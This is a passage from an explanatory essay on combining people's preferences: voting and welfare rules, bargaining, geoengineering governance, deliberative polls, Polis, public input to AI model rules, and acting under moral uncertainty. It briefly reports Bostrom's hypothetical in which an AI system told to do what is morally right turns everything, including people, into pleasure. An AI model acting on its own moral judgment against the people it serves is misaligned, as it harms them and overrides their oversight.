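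It follows that the value of an outcome to the group, *W*, is a weighted sum of its utilities to the individuals, apart from a constant that makes no difference to the ranking:

*W* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ

The third condition means that the group's score for a gamble can depend only on the list of individual scores. For each person and for the group, a gamble's score is the average of the scores for its possible outcomes, weighted by their chances. So if one list of individual scores is a weighted average of two others, the group's score for it must be the same weighted average of the group's scores for those two. Only a weighted sum of the individual scores, plus a constant, always meets this requirement. If we also require the group to prefer one option to another whenever somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other, we can choose weights that are all positive.

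Peter Diamond objected to the second condition in 1967. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug and two equally sick patients. With equal weights, giving the dose to the first patient is as good as tossing a coin for it, since either way the hospital saves one life. Most people think the coin is fairer. A defender of Harsanyi can include fairness in the description of the outcome, so that dying after a fair toss differs from dying because nobody considered you. The sum can then rank the coin toss higher, but the hospital has to find out how much people value fairness.

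### Setting the weights

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. The farmer's 100 and the teacher's 100 were the tops of two separate scales. A specifier could double every number on the farmer's scale, halve his weight and get the same decisions. Interpreting a weight requires comparing how much an outcome matters to one person with how much it matters to another.

In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that science cannot compare different people's satisfaction, because nobody can measure another person's. Amartya Sen answered that we can make some of these comparisons. The burning of Rome may have pleased Nero, but we can be confident that the other Romans lost more than he gained.

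Rough comparisons may be enough to rule out most options. In the cooling example, suppose the third bloc faces deadly heat, and everyone accepts that a given squared distance from a person's favourite level harms that bloc's members between one and two times as much as it harms other people. The best level then lies between 0.9 and 1.32 degrees. The specifier can reject 0, 0.5 and 3, though she still can't name a single best level.

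Other methods try to avoid comparing people's feelings. One sets each person's worst option at 0 and her best at 1, so that every scale has the same range. Another rescales each person's scores so that they all have the same variance, a measure of spread. William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord defend the second method in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* (2020) as a way to give each person or moral theory an equal say.

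The table applies both to the cooling example. It keeps the squared distances and treats every level in the range as an option.

| | Options from 0 to 3 degrees | Options from 0 to 6 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the scales alone | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Equal ranges | 0.85 | 1.76 |
| Equal variances | 0.85 | 1.76 |

Adding 6 degrees to the list of options doubles the amount of cooling chosen, even though nobody wants 6 degrees. The first two blocs dread it, so the specifier has to shrink their scales to fit it in, which makes their objections to 2 or 3 degrees count for less. The third bloc considers 6 degrees no worse than 0, so its scale doesn't shrink.

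The two methods give nearly the same results here, but they can disagree. Suppose there are ten options, and one person cares about just one of them, while another likes five and dislikes five. Equal ranges would make the gap between best and worst options the same size for both people. Equal variances would make the first person's gap about 1.7 times as large, because all her influence goes to one option. Both methods also treat someone who barely minds the weather as having as much at stake as someone whose house will flood.

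Bargaining is another alternative. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), John Nash proposed that people should choose the option with the largest product of gains, where each person's gain is measured against what they would get if talks failed. This method doesn't require comparing different people's scales, because doubling one person's numbers doubles every product, so the same option still has the largest product.

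The result of Nash's rule depends heavily on what happens if talks fail. If the third bloc would then cool by 3 degrees anyway, it has nothing to gain from any agreement and will refuse them all. If an enforceable ban would apply instead, the first bloc will refuse every agreement, and there will be no cooling. If failure meant an even chance of 0 or 3 degrees, and the blocs counted in proportion to their numbers, the rule would give about 1.27 degrees. Nash was describing what rational bargainers would accept, but a party's power to walk away doesn't seem a good reason for a specifier to give its wants more weight.

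### Dividing decisions

People don't need a common ranking for everything. Each household can choose its own dinner, and each country can decide whether to build sea walls. But *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) shows that even a small amount of such freedom can conflict with following a preference that everyone shares.

In his example, one of two people, Prude or Lewd, may read a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because it might do him good, and his second choice is to read it himself.

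| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would rather nobody read the book than read it himself, and Lewd would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man may decide what he reads, the combined ranking must put nobody reading it above Prude reading it, and Lewd reading it above nobody reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it. Respecting both their freedom and this shared preference produces a cycle, in which every option ranks below another.

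One response is that Prude and Lewd could sign a contract under which Prude reads the book and Lewd doesn't. But someone would then have to check that Prude was really reading, which would itself intrude on private life. Sen concluded that a unanimous preference carries less authority when it rests on meddling in other people's affairs. Robert Nozick thought rights should not be part of the ranking at all. In his view, people first exercise their rights, which removes some options, and the group then chooses among the rest.

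Nozick's approach works better for books than for sunlight, because the third bloc can't have a cooler stratosphere while the first keeps the old one. Countries could still divide much of what lies behind the dispute by letting hot countries choose how to spend money on cooling homes, moving crops or defending coasts. Some members of the third bloc may want 3 degrees only because nobody has offered them that money.

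### Agreement for opposite reasons

Acting can be a mistake even when everyone agrees, as the economist Philippe Mongin showed in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2016). Harsanyi's third condition relies on something like the intuition that it is safe to act when everyone agrees.

Suppose two neighbouring countries both favour a cooling programme. The first suffers from drought and is 80 per cent sure that the programme will bring more rain. The second suffers from floods and is 80 per cent sure that it will bring less. More rain would be worth 10 to the first country and −10 to the second, and less rain would be worth the reverse. The programme costs each of them 1. Each expects to gain

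0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 5

so they both vote yes. But whatever the rain does, one gains 10, the other loses 10, and together they are 2 worse off. Their agreement exists only because they have opposite wants and contradictory beliefs. This could easily happen with cooling, because, as Lazard notes, climate models disagree about whether rainfall in some regions would rise or fall.

In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004), Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed to fix the problem by requiring the group to follow unanimous preferences only when people agree about the relevant probabilities. Under their conditions, the group uses a weighted average of people's beliefs and a weighted sum of their utilities. With equal weights, the two neighbours would together put the chance of more rain at 50 per cent, and the programme would be worth −2.

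Officials need not stop people from acting on contradictory beliefs. Few people would forbid a share sale because the buyer expects the price to rise and the seller expects it to fall. But a ministry acting on people's behalf has less reason to go ahead when they agree only because their beliefs conflict. It can find this out only by asking each person what they expect to happen as well as what they want.

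### Trade and threats

People who rank outcomes differently can also make deals. In Forethought's example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops dropping litter, and both think the world is better for it. On a much larger scale, people content with a pleasant ordinary utopia might take the Milky Way, while people who want as much happiness as possible take the other galaxies. Forethought thinks that if very good futures are hard to reach, such deals are the most likely way to reach one.

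The gains from trade depend on how people's views differ, and people with similar views may have less to offer each other. If Annie and Bob both care most about worship but worship different gods, no single act of worship will satisfy them both. Either could probably make a better deal with Claudia, who cares about the environment. Forethought also expects little gain from trade between people who each want to turn as many resources as possible into one very specific thing.

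Cooling looks like a good case for a deal. On the squared measure, reducing it from 3 degrees to 0.9 would spare the first two blocs about five times as much loss as it would cause the third. If a unit of this loss were worth the same amount of money to everyone, the first two could compensate the third and still be far better off.

Once such payments are available, though, a country with no interest in cooling could build the aircraft to be paid not to fly them. Forethought regards threats like this as a serious weakness of trade between rival views. In its example, Alice doesn't care about animals but Bob does, so she threatens to mistreat many of them unless he gives her what she wants. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. If bad things count for more than good ones, a few executed threats are enough to cancel the gains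 from a lot of trade. The people with the best values may also be the least willing to make threats, and so may lose their resources to others.

If the third bloc would cool the planet even when nobody could pay it not to, then paying it to hold back compensates it for giving up something it wants. Otherwise, the payment is ransom. Outsiders may be unable to tell the difference, because a country demanding ransom will claim to want the cooling. Forethought isn't sure that rival groups could agree on a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

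### What people give up under each rule

| Rule | What people give up | A sign that it was a bad choice |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act | The wishes of everyone except whoever wants the most | Others prepare to retaliate |
| Majority vote | Any account of how strongly people feel | The same minority always loses, or the order of votes decides the result |
| Supermajority | The wishes of a majority that wants change | Most people want the change for years and can't get it |
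| Most first choices | Protection from options that can't win | The winner would lose a straight vote against a rival |
| Weighted sum | Protection from exaggeration, and any concern for how losses are spread | People report stronger feelings once they know the rule |
| Equal ranges or variances | Real differences in how much people care | An option nobody wants changes the result |
| Bargaining | The claims of people who would suffer most without a deal | Whoever can best afford to walk away gets nearly everything |
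| Dividing decisions | Any say over what the neighbours do | The neighbours' choices cause serious harm across the boundary |
| Trade | The wishes of people with nothing to offer | People acquire ways to do harm so that others will pay them to stop |

Some of these signs are visible before anyone acts. A specifier can run several rules on the same answers, add and remove options, and see how much the result changes. In the example, the rules give results from 0 to 3 degrees, so choosing a rule is almost the same as choosing the temperature. The choice of rule would hardly matter if they all gave about half a degree.

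### Who can decide on cooling

No body has clear authority to set a level of cooling for the world. The nearest thing to a global rule is a 2010 decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity. The convention's members asked governments to ensure that no climate engineering that may affect biodiversity takes place until there is an adequate scientific basis for it, except for small, controlled research studies. *Conference Of the Parties #17 of the Convention On Biological Diversity* (Roguski, 2026) quotes the decision in full. The United States has never joined the convention.

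Attempts to go further have mostly stalled. According to Lazard, the UN Environment Assembly considered two resolutions on reflecting sunlight and passed neither. A UN Environment Programme working paper of May 2026 found that cooling the planet this way was not currently a viable response to climate change, but supported more research under global oversight. The researchers behind the University of Amsterdam's announcement reply that no small test could show what full-scale cooling would do, so international law requires countries not to develop it. They also object that a seat on a body overseeing research is no substitute for the power to decide.

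Meanwhile, public and private funding for research into solar radiation modification totalled around $340 million worldwide from 2007 to 2025, half of it public, according to POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing for the British Parliament. Britain's government opposes deployment, but a funding body it sponsors will support five small outdoor experiments. No dedicated and binding international framework governs this research. More than 250 people met in Reykjavik in October 2026 to discuss deliberate intervention in the climate. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that the field is still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment.

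So the first row of the cooling table still roughly describes the law, although no country has yet tried to act on it. Weitzman would like countries to agree on the voting rule early, at something like a constitutional convention, before they know whether it will help or hurt them. They may not have long, since Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) sets its scenarios for such decisions in 2036.

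Some governments have already taken sides. *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire* (Church, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the Council of the European Union called for a moratorium on deployment. Church, who campaigns against the technology, adds that African ministers and a growing number of small Pacific island states favour an agreement never to use it. A specifier who guessed countries' preferences from how badly warming threatens them would probably have put those islands in the third bloc.

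## Letting people deliberate before they decide

The rules for combining preferences about cooling the planet all used people's existing rankings. But most people have never thought about how many degrees of cooling they want, so a vote held next week would mostly count first impressions. A specifier could instead bring people together, give them evidence and opposing arguments, and count their preferences only after they have talked.

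Political theorists call this deliberation. Fishkin (2025), in *Trust in the Demos Isn’t Naive — It’s Empirical*, describes it as a meeting of moral equals who exchange reasons, consider evidence and stay open to changing their minds. Philosophers usually imagine a person forming informed preferences alone, or an adviser working them out for her. In deliberation, real people form these preferences together.

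Deliberating in a small group gives people an incentive to learn about an issue. Someone with one vote among millions has little reason to study trade policy, because her vote will almost certainly make no difference. In a group of thirteen, the others will ask her what she thinks and why. People also tend to talk politics with those who already agree with them, so they may hear their first serious opposing argument in a room of strangers.

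### A deliberative poll, step by step

James Fishkin, a professor at Stanford, designed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider an issue properly.

1. Organisers draw a random sample of the population and survey its members before they have seen any material.
2. An advisory committee whose members disagree with each other checks a written briefing, which gives the best arguments for and against each proposal.
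3. The sample gathers in one place, usually for a long weekend, and the organisers assign people at random to small groups. Trained moderators keep the discussion going and hide their own views.
4. Each group agrees on questions, and panels of experts with opposing views answer them in front of everyone.
5. Participants fill in the first questionnaire again, in private.
6. Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires without reading the briefing or attending.

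The groups don't vote by a show of hands or try to agree, which lowers the pressure to conform. The control group shows whether opinion was shifting anyway, for instance because of the news.

A citizens' assembly aims instead to agree on a recommendation. Its members, typically around a hundred or more, meet over several weekends. Citizens' juries do much the same with two dozen people or fewer. Governments often find a recommendation more useful than a table of survey results, but members may hide their doubts to reach one.

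### America in One Room

The best-documented deliberative poll took place in Dallas in September 2019. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes how 526 registered voters discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. All but three stayed to the end. They rated 47 proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the discussions. A control group of 844 people also gave ratings.

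Republicans and Democrats began on opposite sides of 26 of the proposals, with at least 15 per cent of each party at the far end of the scale. Some of the largest changes were on these proposals.

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the US | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
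| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |

The two parties' average ratings moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. Compared with the control group, the parties converged significantly on 20, counting the trade agreement, which both ended up supporting. They ended slightly further apart on the Green New Deal and on expanding oil and gas production.

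People who began at 0 or 10 moved towards the middle, on average, on all 26 proposals. Some of this was bound to happen, since a person at the end of a scale can move only one way, but the change was still significant compared with the control group. Participants also felt warmer towards the other party. Democrats' average warmth rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The control group's ratings hardly changed.

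Most of the changes in opinion did not last. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined the 26 answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative) and surveyed the same people again in July 2020.

| | Before | After | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
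| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Roughly 70 per cent of the shift on immigration had disappeared, as had more than 80 per cent of the shift on foreign policy. Views on health care did not change after the weekend, but compared with changes in the control group, the long-term effects on policy views seem to vanish.

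In October 2020, 59.5 per cent of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3 per cent for Donald Trump, compared with 44.6 and 40.8 per cent in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a "civic awakening". Ten months after deliberating in Dallas, participants followed the campaign more closely than the control group did, knew more about politics in general, and were more likely to think their own opinions worth hearing.

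The raw gap exaggerates the effect. Participants were already 0.33 points more liberal than the controls before they arrived, which is more than the 0.27 points they moved over the weekend. Fishkin and colleagues tried to allow for this by predicting each participant's vote from their characteristics at the start, including their views of both candidates. Participants with middling views still favoured Biden more than the model predicted. So the weekend probably affected some votes, though this is odd because most of the policy opinions had already drifted back.

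Fishkin and colleagues reply that it doesn't matter for consultation if changes of opinion fade, because a government wants to know what people think while the arguments are fresh. That is reasonable for a decision about next year's budget, but less reassuring for a gene drive, because people would live with the mosquitoes for decades after their opinions had shifted back.

### Whether discussion puts the options in a line

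Majority votes can't cycle if the options can be arranged on one line so that each person's preference falls steadily in either direction from their favourite. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested whether deliberation brings people's rankings closer to this pattern.

Coal power is cheap and dirty, wind power is clean and expensive, and gas is in between, so the three can be placed on a line with gas in the middle. Someone who ranks wind first, gas second and coal third fits the line, but someone who ranks coal first, wind second and gas third doesn't, because gas is closer to coal than wind is. For thirteen issues from nine deliberative polls, List and colleagues found the order of options that fitted the most people and recorded what share of people it fitted. They did this both before and after deliberation.

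| Attention the issue had already received | Issues | Share who fitted before | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little, such as how Texas should meet its electricity needs | 7 | 49% | +14 points |
| Some, such as the goals of electricity policy | 3 | 31% | +12 points |
| A lot, such as the future of the British monarchy | 3 | 75% | −1 point |

The changes are more informative than the first column of percentages, which can't be compared fairly between rows because rankings of three options fit a line by chance more often than rankings of five. Discussion helped on unfamiliar issues but, on average, had no effect on famous ones.

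Agreement on the best option fell slightly on average, even though participants came to share a clearer picture of the choice. The effect was larger among those who knew most at the end (15 points, against 5 for the rest), which suggests that they weren't just copying a party's ranking. In eight of the thirteen cases, a different option won the majority vote after deliberation.

Most people are still unfamiliar with the issue of cooling the planet, so discussion might help. Discussion could stop helping once governments have argued about the issue in public for years. It also can't help if the issue involves two separate questions, such as how much to cool and where, and people refuse to treat either as the main one.

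### Mapping opinion with Polis

Flying 500 people to Dallas is expensive and leaves out almost everyone else. Polis, a free online program, lets thousands take part. Anyone can write a short statement, and others vote to agree, disagree or pass. Participants can't reply to each other, which removes most of the reward for insults. The software groups people who vote alike, draws a map of the groups, and picks out statements that every group supports.

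One way to find those statements is to score each one by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees with it, so a group of 800 people has no more weight than a group of 200.

| | Large group | Small group | Everyone | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.18 |
| Statement B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

A majority vote favours A, but the product favours B. People who want attention for what they write therefore have a reason to write statements the other side can accept.

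In 2015 vTaiwan, a project of volunteers and officials in Taiwan, used Polis to discuss whether and how to regulate Uber. Participants first divided into supporters and opponents. Over a few weeks they produced statements that both sides accepted, including one that the government should press taxi companies to match Uber's quality. Later rules reflected several of these points. Chris Horton reported in *The Simple but Ingenious System Taiwan Uses to Crowdsource Its Laws* (2018) that vTaiwan had handled 26 issues and that about 80 per cent had led to some government action. The government was not obliged to act on any of them.

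Participants in Polis see each other's conclusions but few of their reasons, so it is not quite deliberation. Participants also choose whether to take part, so a Polis map shows the divisions among them rather than across the country.

### Statements written by AI

In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a language model to draft statements a group could agree on. Several British participants each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. The system drafted many possible group statements, predicted how each person would rank them, and put forward the winner based on those predicted rankings. Participants then criticised that statement, and the system revised it.

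Participants preferred the system's statements to those of a human mediator 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. But the human mediators were ordinary participants, so the result doesn't show that the system would beat a professional. People may also endorse a statement because it is vague. Two villagers could both accept that "any release should be safe" even if one would allow a release after a year of trials and the other would never allow it.

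Since then, city officials have used similar tools. In early 2025 nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis to discuss the area's future, and AI tools from Google's Jigsaw unit helped to sort their ideas. But Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch surveyed Germans for *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) and found them less willing to join a discussion if an AI system would run it. If people who distrust AI stay away, its summaries will leave out their views, even if the language model improves.

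### Public input to the rules of AI systems

AI companies have used some of these methods to write rules for their own systems. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI system should follow. Participants used Polis to contribute 1,127 statements and cast about 34 votes each. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes this process and how a model was then trained on the resulting rules.

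About half of the public's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's existing principles. The public put more weight on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than a model trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well on language and mathematics. It remained a research model, though Anthropic later added a principle about disability rights to the rules for its Claude models. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced those rules with a long document that its staff wrote, with comments from outside experts.

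The method also removed the hardest questions. Statements that put the common good above individual liberty, or put liberty first, failed because the groups disagreed about them. A rule that keeps only what every group accepts leaves disputed questions to whoever runs the system.

OpenAI asked people to judge examples instead. Its Model Spec is a published account of how its models should behave. In February 2025, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and that August, *Collective alignment* gave the results of a larger effort. In the August study, about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each looked at 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects. They ranked four possible answers to each and explained why.

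OpenAI then had one of its own models rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The figure is hard to interpret because the model had already learned from human preferences, which may have led it to match people's rankings regardless of what the Spec required.

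OpenAI's staff decided what to change. According to *OpenAI collective alignment Model Spec update*, the company accepted a change on political content for a broad audience, and held back changes on erotica and on political content tailored to particular people. There is good reason to be careful with tailored political content, because someone who ranks one persuasive message isn't considering what happens when a campaign sends ten million. OpenAI didn't go back and ask participants whether its proposals matched what they had meant. A later OpenAI page, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, includes collective alignment among the forms of public feedback the company is investing in.

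Neither exercise let people question experts or argue with each other. Meta came closer in October 2023, when it and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held an online deliberative poll on chatbots with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Konya and colleagues want something much larger, a public record of humanity's considered wishes that any institution or developer could use. They hope that better AI will improve the deliberation that guides it. But the OpenAI exercise shows that the model summarising what people want could itself misread them.

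### Groups that drift to extremes

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long warned that discussion can make people more extreme, because members of a group that leans one way hear more arguments for that side and adjust their views to keep up with the people around them.

David Schkade, Sunstein and Reid Hastie tested this in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007). About sixty people discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions in small groups made up of either liberals from Boulder or conservatives from Colorado Springs. The liberal groups became more liberal, the conservative groups became more conservative, and the views within each group became more alike.

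Fishkin and colleagues answer that a deliberative poll removes both causes by mixing the groups, balancing the arguments and keeping final opinions private. *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), by Robert Luskin, Fishkin and others, examined small groups in 21 deliberative polls and found no general shift to the extremes. These results are compatible with Sunstein's. If nine in ten villagers already favoured the release, a ministry that held a separate meeting in each village would recreate the conditions of the Colorado experiment.

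### Who writes the briefing, and who speaks

Fishkin and colleagues think partisans in Dallas changed their views because they had only ever heard one side. If so, giving both sides equal time will usually pull a lopsided group towards the middle. Villagers who favour a release by nine to one have probably heard most of the arguments for it, so the arguments against it will be new to them. Whether they ought to change their minds depends on how good those arguments are, but equal time would move people in the same way even if one side's case were poor.

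Organisers also choose the options. For a later poll on how to reform American democracy, a panel of liberal and conservative political scientists compiled the proposals. Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please* remarks that political scientists are hardly the final authority. The Dallas sample was limited to registered voters, so it contained no undocumented immigrants, though some participants spoke about undocumented relatives and friends.

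In Dallas, groups could send questions to neutral fact-checkers, which gave some protection against a slanted briefing. Over 90 per cent of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence them, but this figure is weaker evidence than it looks because people often don't notice influence. A ministry could let opponents of the release write their half of the briefing and choose their own experts.

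Some people also talk more than others. Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker found in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012) that women in mostly male groups spoke much less than their share when the group decided by majority, and that the gap closed when the decision had to be unanimous. In a private questionnaire, a quiet woman's opinion counts as much as anyone else's, but she has had less chance to change other people's opinions. Moderators can call on her, and groups can start with a round in which everybody speaks.

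### A few hundred people for millions

A random sample of 500 is large enough to estimate what a country would think to within about 4 percentage points. Estimates for groups within the country are less precise. The Dallas sample included about 120 Republicans, so the margin for them is nearer 9 points. A random jury of twelve has a 54 per cent chance of including nobody from a minority that makes up 5 per cent of the population, while an assembly of 160 almost certainly includes someone. Random invitations also don't guarantee a random sample, because people with young children or two jobs are more likely to decline.

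The philosopher Cristina Lafont raises a deeper objection in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). Deliberation is worthwhile only if it changes the panel members' minds, but then their views no longer match the public's, and everyone else has to accept conclusions they haven't reached themselves.

Some governments have dealt with this by putting the panel's proposal to a vote. In British Columbia, an assembly of about 160 people proposed a new voting system. In the 2005 referendum, 57.7 per cent of voters supported it, short of the 60 per cent the government required. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended relaxing the constitutional ban on abortion, and 66 per cent of voters agreed in 2018. A vote lets the public make the final decision, though most voters will not have heard what the assembly heard.

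Governments can also ignore a panel. Gastil (2018), in *The Lessons and Limitations of Experiments in Democratic Deliberation*, notes that only a handful of deliberative reforms have had a lasting impact, and that some have had the opposite of their intended effect.

### Better formed or merely moved

Suppose a ministry holds a weekend deliberative poll and support for the release falls from 60 to 45 per cent. The change alone doesn't show whether people now have a better-formed preference or were just swayed by the persuasive people they met.

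Comparing the small groups, of which Dallas had about forty, gives a first clue to why people changed their minds. If each group moves towards what most of its members thought at the start, social pressure is the likely cause. If groups with different starting points all end up in the same place, they are probably responding to something they share, which could be a sound argument or a slanted briefing. The test with rival presenters, here a second poll with another team's briefing, would help to tell which.

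The ministry should also look at whose views changed. In the polls that List and colleagues studied, the share of factual questions that participants answered correctly rose by about 22 percentage points by the end. If the people who learned most also changed their views most, that supports the explanation that their views became better formed, provided the questions include facts that are inconvenient for each side. Participants could also write the best case against their new view, and people who accept that case could judge whether the participants had understood it.

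But according to Fishkin and colleagues, people who receive the information from a deliberative poll without joining the discussion hardly change their opinions. A critic could conclude that the other participants persuade people, rather than the facts. A defender could answer that people seldom think hard about a leaflet until someone asks them what they make of it. The ministry could test these explanations by having some groups discuss the release without the briefing. If their opinions changed as much as those of the briefed groups, the facts in the briefing had little effect.

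Fading needs a separate test, because a person who returns to her old view may have forgotten the arguments or may have thought of good replies to them. Ten months later, the ministry could show her the reasons she gave at the end of the weekend and ask again. If she says she had forgotten them and goes back to the view she held then, that was still her considered view, and she only needed a reminder. If she remembers them but no longer finds them convincing, the ministry should ask her why before it releases anything.

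## Acting while the specification is uncertain

A ministry can survey its villagers, watch them, inform them and bring them together, and still not know what they want. Suppose it thinks that, after full consideration, they are equally likely to want altered mosquitoes released or the wild ones left alone. The ministry can act on its best guess, or hedge by choosing something that does tolerably well in either case. It can also set up a procedure for deciding and accept the result, or keep its options open by putting off anything that can't be undone.

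### Guessing and hedging

People make most decisions on a best guess, which works well when mistakes are cheap or one candidate is far likelier than the rest. It works badly when a less likely candidate has much more at stake. Suppose an official is 90 per cent confident that only people's interests matter. If so, reducing the number of mosquitoes beats altering them by 5 units, because people also dislike being bitten. She gives a 10 per cent chance to the view that risking a species is gravely wrong, and on that view reducing them is worse by 100. On average, reducing them loses:

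0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5

In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend sums of this kind for moral views that measure value on comparable scales. Putting two views on one scale is as hard as comparing the farmer's 100 with the teacher's. The sum also favours whichever view implies the highest stakes. If the official gave a one in a thousand chance to a view on which the loss was a million units, that view would outweigh everything else she believed.

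The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested an imaginary parliament instead. Each moral view gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain. Delegates who care only about people might concede on the species, where they have just 5 units to lose, in return for votes on the clinic budget. No delegates can win by putting a huge number on what they want, but as in any bargaining, the outcome depends on what happens if they fail to agree.

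Another way to hedge is to divide the resources between the candidates. Suppose the right choice is worth 100 and the wrong one 0. If value rises in proportion to resources, an even split yields 50, the same as guessing does on average. If returns diminish, so that value rises with the square root of resources, the split yields 71 whichever candidate is right. Forethought's *Better Futures* mentions a "grand bargain" that would split the resources of the universe between value systems in this way. Splitting is harder with mosquitoes, because a gene drive released in half a region would spread to the other half.

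### Specifying a procedure

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the term "indirect normativity" for specifying how to find the right values instead of specifying the values themselves. He had in mind a very capable AI system that could search for those values better than its designers could. Extrapolated volition is one way to do this. Another is to tell the system to do whatever is morally right and rely on its better judgment of what that is.

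Bostrom warned that a system built to do what is morally right might turn everything, including people, into whatever produced the most pleasure, if pleasure were all that mattered morally. He considered a compromise in which the system chooses, from the morally permissible actions, the one that best fits people's extrapolated wishes. This protects people only if sparing them is morally permissible. The designers would also need a fallback in case there are no moral truths to find.

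A procedure lets people act without knowing the answer, but they have to choose the procedure with the same limited understanding. They also can't check its results against the right answer, because they don't know it.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, recommend markets and democratic government, which have a longer record. They would ask which institutions tend to produce good futures, without specifying what those futures contain. Prices draw out wants that people can't put into words, and perhaps wants that didn't exist until someone offered a choice. Voters can remove a government that gets things wrong. Goldstein and Salib compare today's pessimists with Marx, who saw real dangers in industrial capitalism but didn't foresee that democracies would respond with welfare states.

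In a discussion of MacAskill (2026), *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, Toby Ord raised a difficulty with a similar case for markets made by another participant. Economists' theorems show that a market without failures reaches a point where nobody can gain unless someone else loses, but at such a point one person could own nearly everything while billions lived in misery. A good outcome may therefore require massive redistribution, in which case much of the benefit would come from the redistribution rather than the market. Goldstein and Salib include redistribution in their proposal and expect voters to demand it, so their case depends on voters keeping enough power to get it.

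### What waiting is worth

Return to the two equally likely candidates. If the ministry chooses now, it gets 50 on average. Suppose it could wait, at a cost of 10, and then choose correctly 80 per cent of the time. It would get

0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70

so waiting is worth 20 more than guessing. The advantage disappears if the ministry would learn less. With a 60 per cent chance of choosing correctly, waiting also yields 50. It disappears too if the ministry already knows a good deal, because someone who is 75 per cent sure of the answer gets 75 by acting at once.

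The sum also assumes that the choice will still be there. Suppose there is a chance *q* that a rival imposes a worthless outcome during the wait, and that the ministry bears the cost of 10 either way. Waiting is then better only if

(1 − *q*) × 80 − 10 > 50

which requires *q* to be below 25 per cent. For the ministry, the rival could be a neighbouring country that releases its own mosquitoes. If so, an agreement with the neighbour that cuts the risk from 40 to 10 per cent is worth more than better surveys, since it raises the value of waiting from 38 to 62.

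Bostrom applied this reasoning to humanity as a whole in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). People may be deeply confused about what would be best, and may not yet be able to imagine it, so they have reason to preserve, and if possible improve, their ability to recognise value and steer towards it. Extinction would end that ability forever, so he concluded that preventing extinction and other permanent catastrophes should come first.

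Some people take the argument further. They are unsure whether humanity's future will be good, but think it is better to survive for now because later generations can always choose to end humanity. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* objects that this fails in the worst futures, whose inhabitants are unlikely to have the ability or the motivation to reflect and change course. The option is valuable only to the extent that people are likely to use it well. It therefore adds little in good futures, where people have no need to change course, and helps most in middling ones, where people have made a serious mistake but can still argue about it.

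### The long reflection

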